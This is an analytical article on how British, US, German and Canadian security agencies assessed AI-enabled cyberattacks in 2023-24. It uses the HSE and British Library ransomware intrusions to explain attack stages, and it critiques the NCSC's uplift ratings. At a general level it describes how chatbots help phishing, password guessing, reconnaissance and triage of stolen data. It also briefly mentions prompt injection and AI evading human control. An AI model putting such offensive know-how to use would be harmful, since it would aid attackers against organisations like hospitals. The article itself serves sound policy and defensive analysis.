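# Government security agencies' early assessments of AI-enabled cyberattack

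## The agencies, the stages of a cyberattack and the events of 2023

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which the attacker uses artificial intelligence for at least one step. The AI might draft a deceptive email or look for a flaw in a program while people do the rest. In 2023 and 2024, government security agencies in several countries published their first assessments of how far AI would change cyberattacks. Over the same two years, governments set up offices that went on to test AI models for hacking ability, in some cases before the developers released them. Much of this work concerns "uplift", meaning how much more an attacker can do, or how much faster, with AI than without it.

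The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the best-known assessment in January 2024. Its analysts divided an attack into stages and estimated how much AI would help attackers at each one. The stages are easiest to follow in a real attack.

### An ordinary ransomware attack

Ransomware is malicious software (malware) that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, so that criminals can demand payment for the key. In May 2021 criminals used a strain called Conti against Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (PwC, 2021), written for the HSE's board, reconstructs the intrusion day by day. The attack came eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT, so it is a fair example of what criminals could do without a chatbot.

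An attack begins with reconnaissance, which the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* defines as research on a target to find possible ways in. A spy service may study one organisation for months, but ransomware gangs mostly do not. According to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a white paper the NCSC and the National Crime Agency published in September 2023, most criminals scan the internet for devices with known weaknesses, or buy access that somebody else has gained, and then work out which victims look worth extorting.

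Social engineering means manipulating people into doing or revealing something that helps the attacker. Its most common form is phishing, a message that tricks the reader into opening a malicious file or giving up a password. Spear-phishing is phishing aimed at chosen individuals. On 16 March 2021, the attackers sent someone at the HSE a phishing email with an Excel file attached. The recipient opened the file two days later, and it infected the computer with malware.

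The attackers then had access to one machine, and on 23 March they made sure that this access would survive a restart. On 31 March the HSE's antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two programs that ransomware groups commonly use, but the software was in monitoring mode and blocked neither. PwC found no significant activity in the next five weeks.

Lateral movement, the spread from the first machine to others on connected networks, started on 7 May. The attackers began using accounts with administrator privileges, broke into HSE servers, and had reached seven hospitals by 12 May. At one hospital, after many failed attempts to log in, they probably got in by exploiting a known but unpatched vulnerability.

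A vulnerability is a weakness in software, a system or a process, and an exploit is a tool or piece of code that takes advantage of one. Software makers issue patches for the vulnerabilities they learn about, but users who have not installed them remain at risk. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers begin to use before a patch exists, so even users who keep their software up to date are exposed.

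Zero-days are expensive to develop, and the NCSC and the National Crime Agency judged in their white paper that criminals have little need to develop their own. In June 2023, about 700 of the Microsoft Exchange mail servers in one tracking project, roughly a tenth, still lacked patches that had been available since February. Criminals also use new patches to work out the flaws they repair, and an exploit usually circulates on criminal forums in less than a week. One exception is the gang Cl0p, which used a zero-day in the file-transfer product MOVEit. Zero-days were also becoming more prominent across cyberattacks of all kinds. The NCSC and partner agencies in four other countries listed the 15 vulnerabilities that attackers most routinely exploited in 2023. Most of these had started out as zero-days, compared with fewer than half of those on the 2022 list.

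Exfiltration is the copying of data out of the victim's network. On 12 and 13 May the attackers browsed folders in the HSE and several hospitals, bundled files into archives and visited file-sharing websites. At about one in the morning on 14 May they ran the ransomware. The HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain the damage, and many doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. The attackers posted a decryption key six days later without receiving a ransom, but recovery took more than four months. PwC described the attackers' techniques and software as relatively well known.

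On 28 October 2023 a gang called Rhysida disabled most of the British Library's online systems after stealing about 600 gigabytes of files, close to half a million documents. The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) describes how the gang chose them. It copied whole sections of the finance, technology and personnel drives, searched the rest of the network for file and folder names containing words such as "passport" or "confidential", and forced the system to make backup copies of 22 databases. This method was crude and left a very large number of files to read. More than four months after the attack, the Library had not finished analysing what the gang had taken.

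Criminals can buy what they need for most of these stages from one another. According to the NCSC white paper, stolen passwords typically sold for under $100, the source code of one ransomware strain for as little as $2,000, and tested access to a company's network for thousands. Any estimate of uplift has to allow for this market, because an attacker without AI can already pay for many of the skills he lacks. A model helps him only where it is cheaper, faster or better than what is on sale.

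### Attacks that use AI, attacks on AI, and AI in defence

Government papers on AI and cybersecurity often combine three subjects that call for different evidence. The first is attacks that use AI, such as when a criminal has a chatbot write phishing emails to a hospital. The second is attacks on AI systems, such as when a spy breaks into an AI company to steal a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs. These attacks may not use AI. The third is the use of AI for defence, for instance to spot malicious emails or to help defenders find flaws in their own software before anyone else does. An agency can work for years on protecting AI systems and learn little about how much AI helps hackers.

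The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed all three subjects as separate aims in its roadmap for AI. However, under malicious use of AI, CISA (2023) included the protection of AI systems from "adversarial manipulation or abuse", which is a different problem. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, separated these subjects more clearly in its 2024 guidelines. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* lists the risks the guidelines are based on as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in design. The category of attacks using AI was broad, and the examples in Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* include physical attacks by autonomous machines. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment had a narrower subject and left out threats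 to AI tools.

### What the agencies do

The NCSC is the public-facing part of GCHQ, Britain's secretive signals intelligence agency, which gathers intelligence from communications and computer systems abroad. The NCSC's own work is defensive. Since 2016 it has published guidance for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and helped them when attacks succeed. On the day of the British Library attack, its staff joined the Library's crisis meeting at 2 p.m. and advised on what to do and what to tell people.

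Through the NCSC, GCHQ advises on keeping hackers out, but it also takes part in offensive operations. It is one of four partners in the National Cyber Force, along with the Ministry of Defence, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and a defence laboratory. The National Cyber Force's *About us* dates the force to 2020 and describes its work as offensive operations "in and through cyberspace".

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems, the government networks that hold classified information or serve military and intelligence purposes. It is linked to offensive operations through US Cyber Command, the military command responsible for them. In 2023 the same general led both organisations. In September 2023 the NSA announced an AI Security Center, which later took on testing models for offensive cyber capability.

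CISA is a civilian agency that helps defend the federal government's civilian networks and advises the companies and local authorities that run critical infrastructure such as power and water. It does not spy abroad or carry out offensive operations. It learns about attackers largely from victims, security companies and other agencies, whereas GCHQ and the NSA can also watch attackers directly.

Much of what GCHQ and the NSA learn is classified. Officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security, and they grade it by how serious the damage would be, up to "top secret". A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see material up to a given grade. The holder may see only the material within that grade that they need for a particular job.

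Readers of a public assessment therefore often get a conclusion without all the evidence for it. The NCSC drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources for its January 2024 paper, and outsiders cannot tell which sources support which judgement. Secrecy can also divide the testing of models. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which has a classified annex, assigned unclassified testing, including for cybersecurity, to the Department of Commerce and directed other agencies to build up classified testing in their own fields.

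### 2023 and Executive Order 14110

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and during 2023 chatbots that could write fluent prose and working code became available to anyone with an internet connection. In response, the UK held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The same month, it founded the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) to test advanced models.

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which instructed US federal agencies. Its security provisions mainly concerned the "dual-use foundation model", defined as a general model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks posing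 a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks. One was "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many different targets. The others were helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards against misuse.

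The cyber example covers only finding flaws and writing exploits. It leaves out phishing, which is how the attackers entered the HSE. The list was open-ended, so a model that was very good at deceiving people might still have qualified, but the drafters chose the most technical stage of an attack to illustrate the danger.

Biden also told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. He did so under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing to find flaws or dangerous behaviour in an AI system. The government's standards institute, NIST, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results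 of any tests they had run for a list of dangers that included "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits".

The reporting duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. During that interim period, a company that had never tested its model for hacking ability had no hacking results to report, and the reporting clause gave officials no right to run tests themselves.

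Homeland Security's tasks on cybersecurity and infrastructure were defensive:

- Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might make it more vulnerable, and had to repeat the exercise at least once a year. CISA's director coordinated the work across sectors.
- The department had 180 days to build NIST's framework for managing AI risks into safety and security guidelines for infrastructure operators.
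- It had to set up an advisory board of AI experts from companies, universities and government.
- It had 180 days to complete a trial of AI, such as large language models, for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in government software. The Department of Defense had to run the same kind of trial on national security systems.

The last of these tasks gave two departments half a year to put automated vulnerability discovery to use, although the order's definition of a dual-use model treated the same ability as a sign of danger. The two uses require the same skill but differ in who owns the software and what happens to a flaw once someone has found it.

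President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In June 2026 he signed his own order on advanced models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order, developers may choose to give the government access to their models, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. The process for measuring those capabilities is classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

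## The UK National Cyber Security Centre's assessment of January 2024

The NCSC published its assessment on 24 January 2024, twelve weeks after the Bletchley summit. The assessment's main forecast was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mostly by improving attacks that criminals and spies were already carrying out. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the use of AI in cyberattacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" in the agency's press release.

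### The NCSC on chatbots in 2023

The agency had first taken a position ten months earlier, in a blog post published on 14 March 2023 by two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J. *ChatGPT and large language models* discussed the systems behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. They argued that such a model was most useful to someone who could check its work. An expert could save time by having a chatbot write simple code and correcting the mistakes, but would do better to write complex malware from scratch. A beginner could not spot the mistakes, so the directors saw only a "low risk" that a less-skilled attacker would write highly capable malware. They expected the balance to change as models improved.

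They were more worried about phishing, because a model can write fluently in languages the attacker does not speak. They also considered a criminal who breaks into a network, gets stuck, and asks a chatbot how to gain more privileges or find data. The answer might help him do things he lacked the skill to do alone, but it could also be wrong in a way that exposed him. The trade press took the post as reassurance, and Infosecurity Magazine titled its article *NCSC Calms Fears Over ChatGPT Threat*. Another NCSC post, which the magazine also covered, dealt largely with prompt injection, in which attackers feed a model text that manipulates its output. Because this is an attack on AI, it has little bearing on how much AI helps attackers.

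The NCSC wrote about attackers again in its annual review of November 2023. It judged that in the short term AI was more likely to amplify existing threats than to create wholly new ones, according to ITPro's *NCSC: AI will increase speed and scale of critical infrastructure attacks*. In the January assessment, the NCSC kept this central idea and added a breakdown by type of attacker and stage of attack, with probabilities for many of the forecasts.

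### Sources and probabilities

The NCSC's assessment team makes judgements based on both secret and public material, a practice known as "all-source" analysis. Its analysts express likelihood using the probability yardstick, a fixed scale that matches certain phrases to ranges of probability. The Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm developed the scale in the early 2000s, and analysts across the UK government now use an updated version (Defence Intelligence, *Communicating probability*, 2023).

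The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for these analysts, maintains the yardstick. The ranges below come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The right-hand column matches each phrase with a judgement from the January 2024 paper.

| Phrase | Probability | Example from the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | None |
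| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% | None |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% | More advanced uses of AI appear before 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Highly capable states hold enough malware to train a model that writes undetected malware |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% | Criminals' use of AI to gain access adds to the ransomware threat |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% | Sophisticated uses stay with attackers who have the data, expertise and resources |
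| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. The ranges have gaps between them for a similar reason. TNW (2024) described "realistic possibility", as defined in the NCSC's own chart, as "not quite odds-on, but near enough". The NCSC judged advanced uses of AI "unlikely" to appear before 2025, which was less than a year away, but by its definition that still meant a chance of between a quarter and about a third.

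The yardstick measures how likely an event is. PHIA describes a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which depends on the information available, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the subject is changing. An analyst can think an event almost certain and still have only moderate confidence in that judgement. The NCSC's paper has no confidence ratings, although AI was changing quickly. The Record's *British intelligence warns AI will cause surge in ransomware volume and impact* confused the two scales by calling "almost certain" the highest confidence rating that British analysts use.

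The NCSC said it uses the yardstick for every judgement and prediction, but some of its forecasts contain no yardstick phrase. The analysts wrote that malware development "will continue to rely on human expertise" and that generative AI "will make it difficult for everyone" to recognise phishing. They also wrote that AI "has the potential" to produce malware that "could evade detection", provided someone trains it on good enough data. PHIA advises against this sort of conditional wording because it suggests a judgement without committing the analyst to one.

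### Three classes of attacker and five stages

In the paper's central table, the analysts sorted attackers into three classes by skill and resources, and rated the uplift they expected each class to get from AI over two years. The top class is highly capable states, which are skilled in both AI and hacking. The middle class consists of other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised crime groups, all of which are good at hacking but have some limits on resources. The novices are less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause.

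| Attacker | Reconnaissance | Social engineering, including phishing and password theft | Tools (malware and exploits) | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Other capable states, hacking companies, organised crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
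| Novices | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | No uplift | Uplift |

The key ranks the ratings, from lowest to highest, as "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift". Plain "uplift" is therefore stronger than "moderate uplift", and the NCSC expected AI to help novices with reconnaissance more than it would help states. The paper does not define how much uplift each rating represents.

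The assessment itself may use "moderate" inconsistently. Its eighth paragraph forecasts "moderate capability uplift" in social engineering, reconnaissance and exfiltration for less advanced states and most commercial hacking companies. The table gives the same attackers the higher rating, "uplift", for social engineering and exfiltration. The difference might arise because the paragraph covers eighteen months and the table two years, but it is at least as likely that the paragraph uses "moderate" in its everyday sense.

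For the tools of highly capable states, the analysts gave a probability, "realistic possibility of uplift", while every other cell in the table gives only the size of the gain. Read literally, the phrase means there was a chance of just under one in two that these states would gain a good deal. It leaves open whether they would otherwise gain a little or nothing.

### A novice criminal with a chatbot

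Suppose an opportunistic criminal wants to extort money from a mid-sized accountancy firm in Leeds. He can follow instructions he finds online but cannot program, and he writes poor English.

The NCSC forecast "uplift" in reconnaissance, the attacker's first step. A chatbot with internet access can list a firm's staff and summarise what they do. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report by Maia Hamin and Stewart Scott for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, appeared three weeks after the NCSC's paper and examined many of the same stages. *Hacking with AI* concluded that this kind of help reveals little that a patient person could not find by hand, but lets an unskilled attacker get through more targets. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that AI would speed up the search for devices that still lack a recent patch, giving defenders less time to install one.

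Next he needs a password. The NCSC expected AI to help him most with social engineering, which it gave the highest rating in its table. His old phishing emails were full of mistakes that put people on their guard. Now a model writes a polite message from a supposed client, along with a convincing invoice, and one of the accountants types her password into a fake login page. The NCSC forecast "moderate uplift" for tools, so the chatbot might help him adapt a short script.

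The novice then gets stuck, because he has one person's account and the client records are on a server he cannot reach. Moving from that account to the server is called lateral movement, and the NCSC expected AI to give a novice no help with it.

An attacker who reaches a firm's records can use AI to summarise thousands of documents and pick out the ones most likely to frighten the firm into paying. The gang that stole data from the British Library relied on a crude search of file names. The NCSC judged that faster analysis of stolen data would almost certainly make attacks on the UK more damaging.

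AI therefore helps novices most at the beginning and end of an attack. They can break into more accounts than before, and although they often cannot do much with them alone, they can sell the access to a ransomware gang able to carry out the rest of the attack. The NCSC therefore expected more break-ins and, through them, more ransomware. It did not expect new kinds of attack, because those would probably require new tools or new ways of moving through a network, and the analysts forecast the least uplift in those two areas for most attackers.

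The assessment's ransomware forecast was weaker than its publicity suggested. The NCSC judged that AI would "likely" add to the ransomware threat, which means a probability of 55% to 75%. On the day of publication, its press office included ransomware in the "almost certain" forecast for cyberattacks in general, which means a probability of at least 95%. The Record then reported that British intelligence was almost certain that ransomware attacks would increase.

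### Why capable states would keep the advanced uses, and for how long

The NCSC thought AI might be able to write malware that security software fails to recognise, but only if it was trained on high-quality exploits. Few people have a large collection of these, though the NCSC considered it a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough. An attacker would also need people who understand both AI and hacking, as well as equipment, time and money. The NCSC concluded that sophisticated uses of AI in cyberattacks were highly likely to remain limited to the few attackers who had all of these.

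Some open evidence supports the point about data. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Mercer and Watson, 2024), a briefing paper from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, explained why good examples of malicious code are scarce. Legal and ethical concerns discourage researchers from sharing dangerous code, and people who own the best exploits have no reason to publish them, since one can sell for as much as $7 million. Models therefore learn mainly from common and fairly simple examples. Mercer and Watson thought this also limited models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which their makers had trained further on malicious material. That material may include more of the dark web, but the most valuable techniques are not there either.

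Mercer and Watson also wrote that only states, platform owners and security companies have access to the most sophisticated malware, and that human experts still had to check models' work. They cited the NCSC assessment for both statements, so their paper is weaker support for these points than it looks.

DFRLab's review of published tests is more independent. In a 2023 study, GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, was not significantly better at finding vulnerabilities in Java code than a program that guessed according to how common each type was. OpenAI reported that its successor, GPT-4, was less effective than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities and did poorly at building exploits. The NCSC's caution was reasonable for the models publicly available in January 2024.

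The argument is weaker as a forecast because it depends on the assumption that an attacker who wants advanced malware must train a model on exploits. A general model might become good enough at reading and writing ordinary code to find flaws without being trained on a collection of exploits. The attacker would then not need to obtain data or pay for training, because the company that built the model would already have paid for both.

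The NCSC assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years its forecast covered, and warned that a breakthrough could have serious consequences for malware and zero-day development. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gave the example of artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous systems that surpass people at most intellectual tasks. It advised keeping the assumption under review but did not say what would count as a breakthrough. If models became far better at hacking while remaining well short of general intelligence, a reader could not tell whether the forecast still applied. DFRLab gave more practical warning signs, writing that its conclusions would change if models began to write correct code much more reliably or to carry out tasks on their own.

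The NCSC did not expect the states' advantage to last. Criminals were already renting out ransomware to people who could not write it, and the NCSC judged it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools in the same way. Buyers would need money, but no training data and little expertise. The National Crime Agency had found that criminals were already building their own generative AI and offering it as a service. The NCSC considered it only a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread.

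The NCSC also expected attackers to train models on the data they stole, which would make later attacks faster and more precise. The Record called this a positive feedback loop. Stolen data would probably help with some stages of an attack more than others. An accountancy firm's emails would help a criminal imitate its clients but would not teach a model to write exploits. The NCSC treated the shortage of data as one problem for reconnaissance, social engineering and malware, although the thefts it described would mostly ease the shortage for the first two.

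### Would AI help novices with malware?

The paper appears to contradict itself about malware. In the sixth paragraph, the analysts wrote that any limited uplift in developing malware and exploits would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable. But in the table, they gave novices "moderate uplift (from low base)" in this area and organised criminals, who are already capable, only "minimal uplift".

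The phrase "from low base" could explain why novices have the higher rating. If the analysts compared each class of attacker with its own starting point, a beginner who produces a first crude exploit has gained more than an expert who works slightly faster, even though the expert's exploit is still much better. It does not explain why novices have any uplift if only capable attackers benefit.

The two passages are consistent if the paragraph is about difficult work and the table also covers easy work. DFRLab's findings support this reading. DFRLab thought that models could give less-skilled attackers modest help with simple exploits for known weaknesses, such as a web form that does not check what visitors type into it. It also ran a small experiment in June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never written code, spent a week on online hacking puzzles using either ChatGPT or Google Search.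 ChatGPT was quicker at supplying simple commands, but it misled people on harder problems. For example, its attempt to reverse an encryption step produced a string with 25 of the 30 characters in the right place, and the beginners could not easily see the error. One participant lost more than an hour to a wrong answer of this kind. Four people are too few to measure uplift, but the experiment illustrates how a beginner might gain on simple tasks and fail on complex ones.

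The criminal market provides another explanation. Novices can get better malware without developing it themselves, and the analysts predicted in the table that commercial hacking companies and organised criminals would pass AI-enabled tools on to novices. On this explanation, the paragraph would be about who can make the tools and the table about who ends up with them.

Both readings are plausible and consistent with the 2023 blog post, which rated the risk low only for "highly capable" malware, but the NCSC did not say which it meant. A hospital security manager who wanted to know whether amateurs would soon have better malware could have found support for either answer.

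The forecast for lateral movement is harder to defend. David C and Paul J had singled out help inside a network as a particular risk, but ten months later the NCSC rated lateral movement "no uplift" for novices without giving a reason. Participants in DFRLab's experiment found ChatGPT especially useful for commands that search through files, which an intruder might use to look for passwords, so DFRLab expected a slight benefit. But the experiment's puzzles were much simpler than a hospital's network, and ChatGPT often refused when participants asked outright how to gain higher privileges. AI probably gave novices a small amount of help in early 2024, so "minimal uplift" would have been the safer rating.

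### What the NCSC left out

The NCSC did not cite a case, experiment or study for any of its fifteen ratings. It stated that attackers of every type were already using AI "to varying degrees" but gave no example. DFRLab noted that the public version of the assessment did not explain its reasoning in detail, and singled out exfiltration, where the NCSC had not specified how AI would help. This complaint is only partly fair, because DFRLab was looking mainly for new ways to smuggle data past defenders, on which it found little research. The NCSC meant that AI would help attackers choose and read the data, which it explained in two sentences elsewhere in the paper but not beside the rating.

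The NCSC forecast "uplift" in social engineering by highly capable states, but DFRLab cited two studies in which people clicked on phishing links less often when a language model had written the email than when a fairly expert human had. A spy service with good writers and linguists might therefore gain little from a chatbot. However, DFRLab thought skilled attackers could benefit from faked audio and video. The NCSC may also have had intelligence about how states were using AI, though its readers had no way to find out whether it did.

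The main forecast also does not say how volume or impact would be measured. "Volume" could mean attempted attacks, successful ones or reports to the authorities, and "impact" could mean money, disruption or the sensitivity of what was stolen. Existing statistics measure different things. The UK's data protection regulator recorded 874 ransomware incidents in the first three quarters of 2023, compared with 739 in all of 2022, according to The Record. Muncaster (2024), in *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning*, cited an estimate that ransomware gangs worldwide took a record of at least $1 billion in 2023, and government figures showing that 59% of mid-sized UK businesses and 69% of large ones suffered attacks in a single year. One of these numbers could rise while another fell, for instance if gangs attacked more often but fewer victims paid.

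Even an agreed measure would not show what AI had contributed. The regulator's figures imply that ransomware incidents in 2023 were already running more than 50% above the 2022 rate, before the NCSC's forecast period began. If that trend continued, the forecast of higher volume would look correct whether or not AI had any effect. The analysts made the problem worse by writing in their last paragraph that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had used AI effectively. Such increases could just as well come from more gangs, easier access to rented ransomware or more complete reporting.

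The NCSC expected AI to help defenders detect attacks and build more secure systems, and wrote that this would offset some of the threat. It did not estimate how much, and called for more work on the question. It also did not make clear whether its forecast increase in attacks already accounted for this offset.

The table also treats AI as an assistant that helps a person with one stage at a time, and does not cover a system that carries out several stages by itself. DFRLab gave this possibility its own section but found no evidence that language models could yet do it. In one set of tests it cited, GPT-4 working alone completed 42% of command-line tasks and 29% of web-browsing tasks. An attacker could not rely on that for a whole intrusion. But a system that worked reliably would undermine the NCSC's ratings, because a novice who could hand over the entire job would no longer need to manage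 lateral movement himself.

### Reception in 2024

Outside experts mostly agreed with the assessment. Muncaster, a journalist writing for a trade publication, thought it significant because security companies had dominated the discussion and readers struggled to separate real threats from hype. The three specialists he interviewed all agreed with the NCSC, but they worked for technology companies and offered opinions and examples without testing the ratings. One of them, Jason Nurse, who was also an academic at the University of Kent, went further than the NCSC by arguing that automation was already making it easier for criminals to find vulnerabilities. He considered deepfakes a more pressing threat than malware that adapts to its victim's system.

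Mercer and Watson asked whether generative AI could create new malware by itself, exploit unknown vulnerabilities and get past the best defences, and concluded that it could not. They pointed out that detections of novel malware had not risen noticeably since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which they saw as consistent with the NCSC's view that the change was gradual. This evidence supports the NCSC's low ratings for malware, although security companies can count only what they detect. It has almost no bearing on phishing, where the NCSC expected more uplift, because malware detections would not capture an attack in which a criminal used a chatbot to trick someone out of a password. Mercer and Watson noted that 75% of the intrusions detected in the previous year had involved no malware.

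Politicians were less careful to distinguish gradual from radical change. In January, Cameron had said that AI "does not transform the risk landscape in the near term". Later that year Pat McFadden, the minister who wrote the foreword to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024*, said that AI was "transforming the cyber threat" and that criminals were using it to increase the volume and impact of attacks. He presented the January forecast as having already happened, and gave no probability or figures.

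There is a good case for the format despite its gaps. An agency that published its evidence might reveal which networks it can watch, and lose the ability to watch them. The yardstick gives officials a shared vocabulary, which matters because people attach different numbers to a word like "likely". The government's all-source analysts also have to follow common standards, according to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*. Outsiders cannot check how well a particular paper meets those standards, but a company selling security software does not have to follow them at all. The NCSC also committed itself to probabilities, a time limit and separate ratings for different attackers. DFRLab could compare its findings with the NCSC's stage by stage, and find differences, only because the assessment was that specific.

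Secrecy accounts for only some of the omissions. The NCSC could have cited its academic and public sources, defined "moderate uplift", chosen a measure of volume and added confidence ratings without exposing any secret. It kept the yardstick's language in its next assessment, which extended the forecast to 2027.

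## Assessments by Germany, Canada and the UK government in 2023 and 2024

Three months after the NCSC's assessment, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a paper on AI and cyberattack. The BSI is a civilian agency and, unlike the NCSC, is not part of an intelligence service. The UK government had already covered the subject in a paper for the Bletchley summit in October 2023, and Canada's cyber agency followed in October 2024. All three expected AI to improve phishing and help less-skilled attackers. They said less about new malware and attacks that run without a human operator, and agreed less on these topics.

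### How the agencies reached their judgements

Version 1.0 of the BSI's *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* (2024) is dated 23 April 2024. In the abstract, the researchers said it was unclear how disruptive the new models would be. According to the agency's press release, reproduced in Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2024), they first identified AI applications that people could already use to attack computers, then assessed how these threats might develop in the near future. In her slides *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung* (2024), the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, listed tracking such attacks among the tasks of the agency's AI centre, separately from protecting AI systems and using AI for defence.

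The German assessment surveyed available tools, whereas the NCSC had started with types of attacker and drawn partly on secret intelligence. Outsiders can check the German work more easily, because anyone with access to the same tools can try them. But a survey of available tools shows what attackers could do, not necessarily what they are doing, and it misses any tools that spy services have built for themselves.

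The UK government (2023) published its papers for the summit on 25 October, a week before the meeting, and stated that the main discussion paper did not represent government policy. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covers hacking, but also terrorism, disinformation and weapons, so it gives cyberattack only a few lines. It draws on research, intelligence assessments, expert opinion and open sources. It excludes military risks and looks no further than 2025, and for some judgements only 18 months ahead. It uses the same probability yardstick as the NCSC.

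The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, much as the NCSC is part of GCHQ. It released its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* on 30 October 2024 (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2024). The assessment is based on classified and public information available by 20 September 2024 and includes forecasts up to 2026. AI is the first of the five trends it covers. On its probability scale, "almost certainly" begins at 90%, compared with 95% in Britain, so the phrase is a slightly weaker claim in the Canadian assessment.

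### Phishing and less-skilled attackers

The BSI's boldest claim was about phishing. In *BSI*, the German technology news site heise online, which had exclusive access to the paper, quoted the agency as warning of an "unprecedented quality" of phishing attempts. Like the NCSC, the BSI pointed to fluent messages in languages the attacker barely knows, and it concluded that defenders can no longer rely on checks for spelling mistakes and odd phrasing. The claim was about the present, and the BSI's staff could test it by asking a chatbot to write an email.

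The BSI also described how AI can help attackers get passwords by guessing, without deceiving anyone. Attackers have traditionally tried huge numbers of passwords from dictionaries, but a model trained on real passwords from leaked databases guesses correctly more often. The NCSC had put passwords in the same row of its table as phishing but did not mention this method. The BSI thought AI had also seriously weakened captchas, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs.

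Canadian analysts judged that criminals and states were "almost certainly" already using language models to manipulate people. They included deepfakes, which are faked audio or video of a trusted person, in this judgment. The Government of Canada edition prints the endnotes, and its public sources include a news report about a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The NCSC had published no examples of this kind.

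All three thought AI made attacks easier for people with little skill. The UK government made the strongest claim, that generative AI would "almost certainly" enable less sophisticated attackers "to conduct previously unattainable attacks". Taken literally, this goes further than the NCSC's forecast three months later, which predicted no help for novices in moving through a network. The body of the annex makes a weaker claim, that AI lowers the barriers for people "seeking to conduct" such attacks, some of whom could still fail. The government's forecast also covers threats of every kind, so it would be correct even if AI only enabled new crimes that involve no hacking, such as fraud using a cloned voice.

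The British papers also differed on ransomware. In October, the UK government judged it "highly likely" that criminals' use of AI would make ransomware, among other crimes, more frequent and sophisticated. In January, the NCSC judged it only "likely" that AI would contribute to the ransomware threat, even though this was a more modest forecast. Neither paper explained its wording. The Canadian analysts were almost certain that ransomware would keep growing unless the gangs faced serious disruption, but they attributed its growth to rented ransomware, attacks on software suppliers and high profits, and did not mention AI as a cause.

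### Malware and software flaws

The BSI found that language models could write simple malware. Researchers had also built early demonstrations in which AI generated malware or mutated it, changing the code so that security software is less likely to recognise it. But heise online reported that automated changes to existing malware were still mainly a research subject. The BSI had found no AI that could write advanced, previously unknown malware on its own, disguise code by complicated methods, or find and exploit zero-days independently.

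The BSI's finding covered only what AI could do "on its own". It did not rule out a skilled programmer gaining a lot from AI, for example by using a model to finish an advanced piece of malware in half the time. The finding also described the situation in April 2024, and how long it would stay true depended on how quickly models improved.

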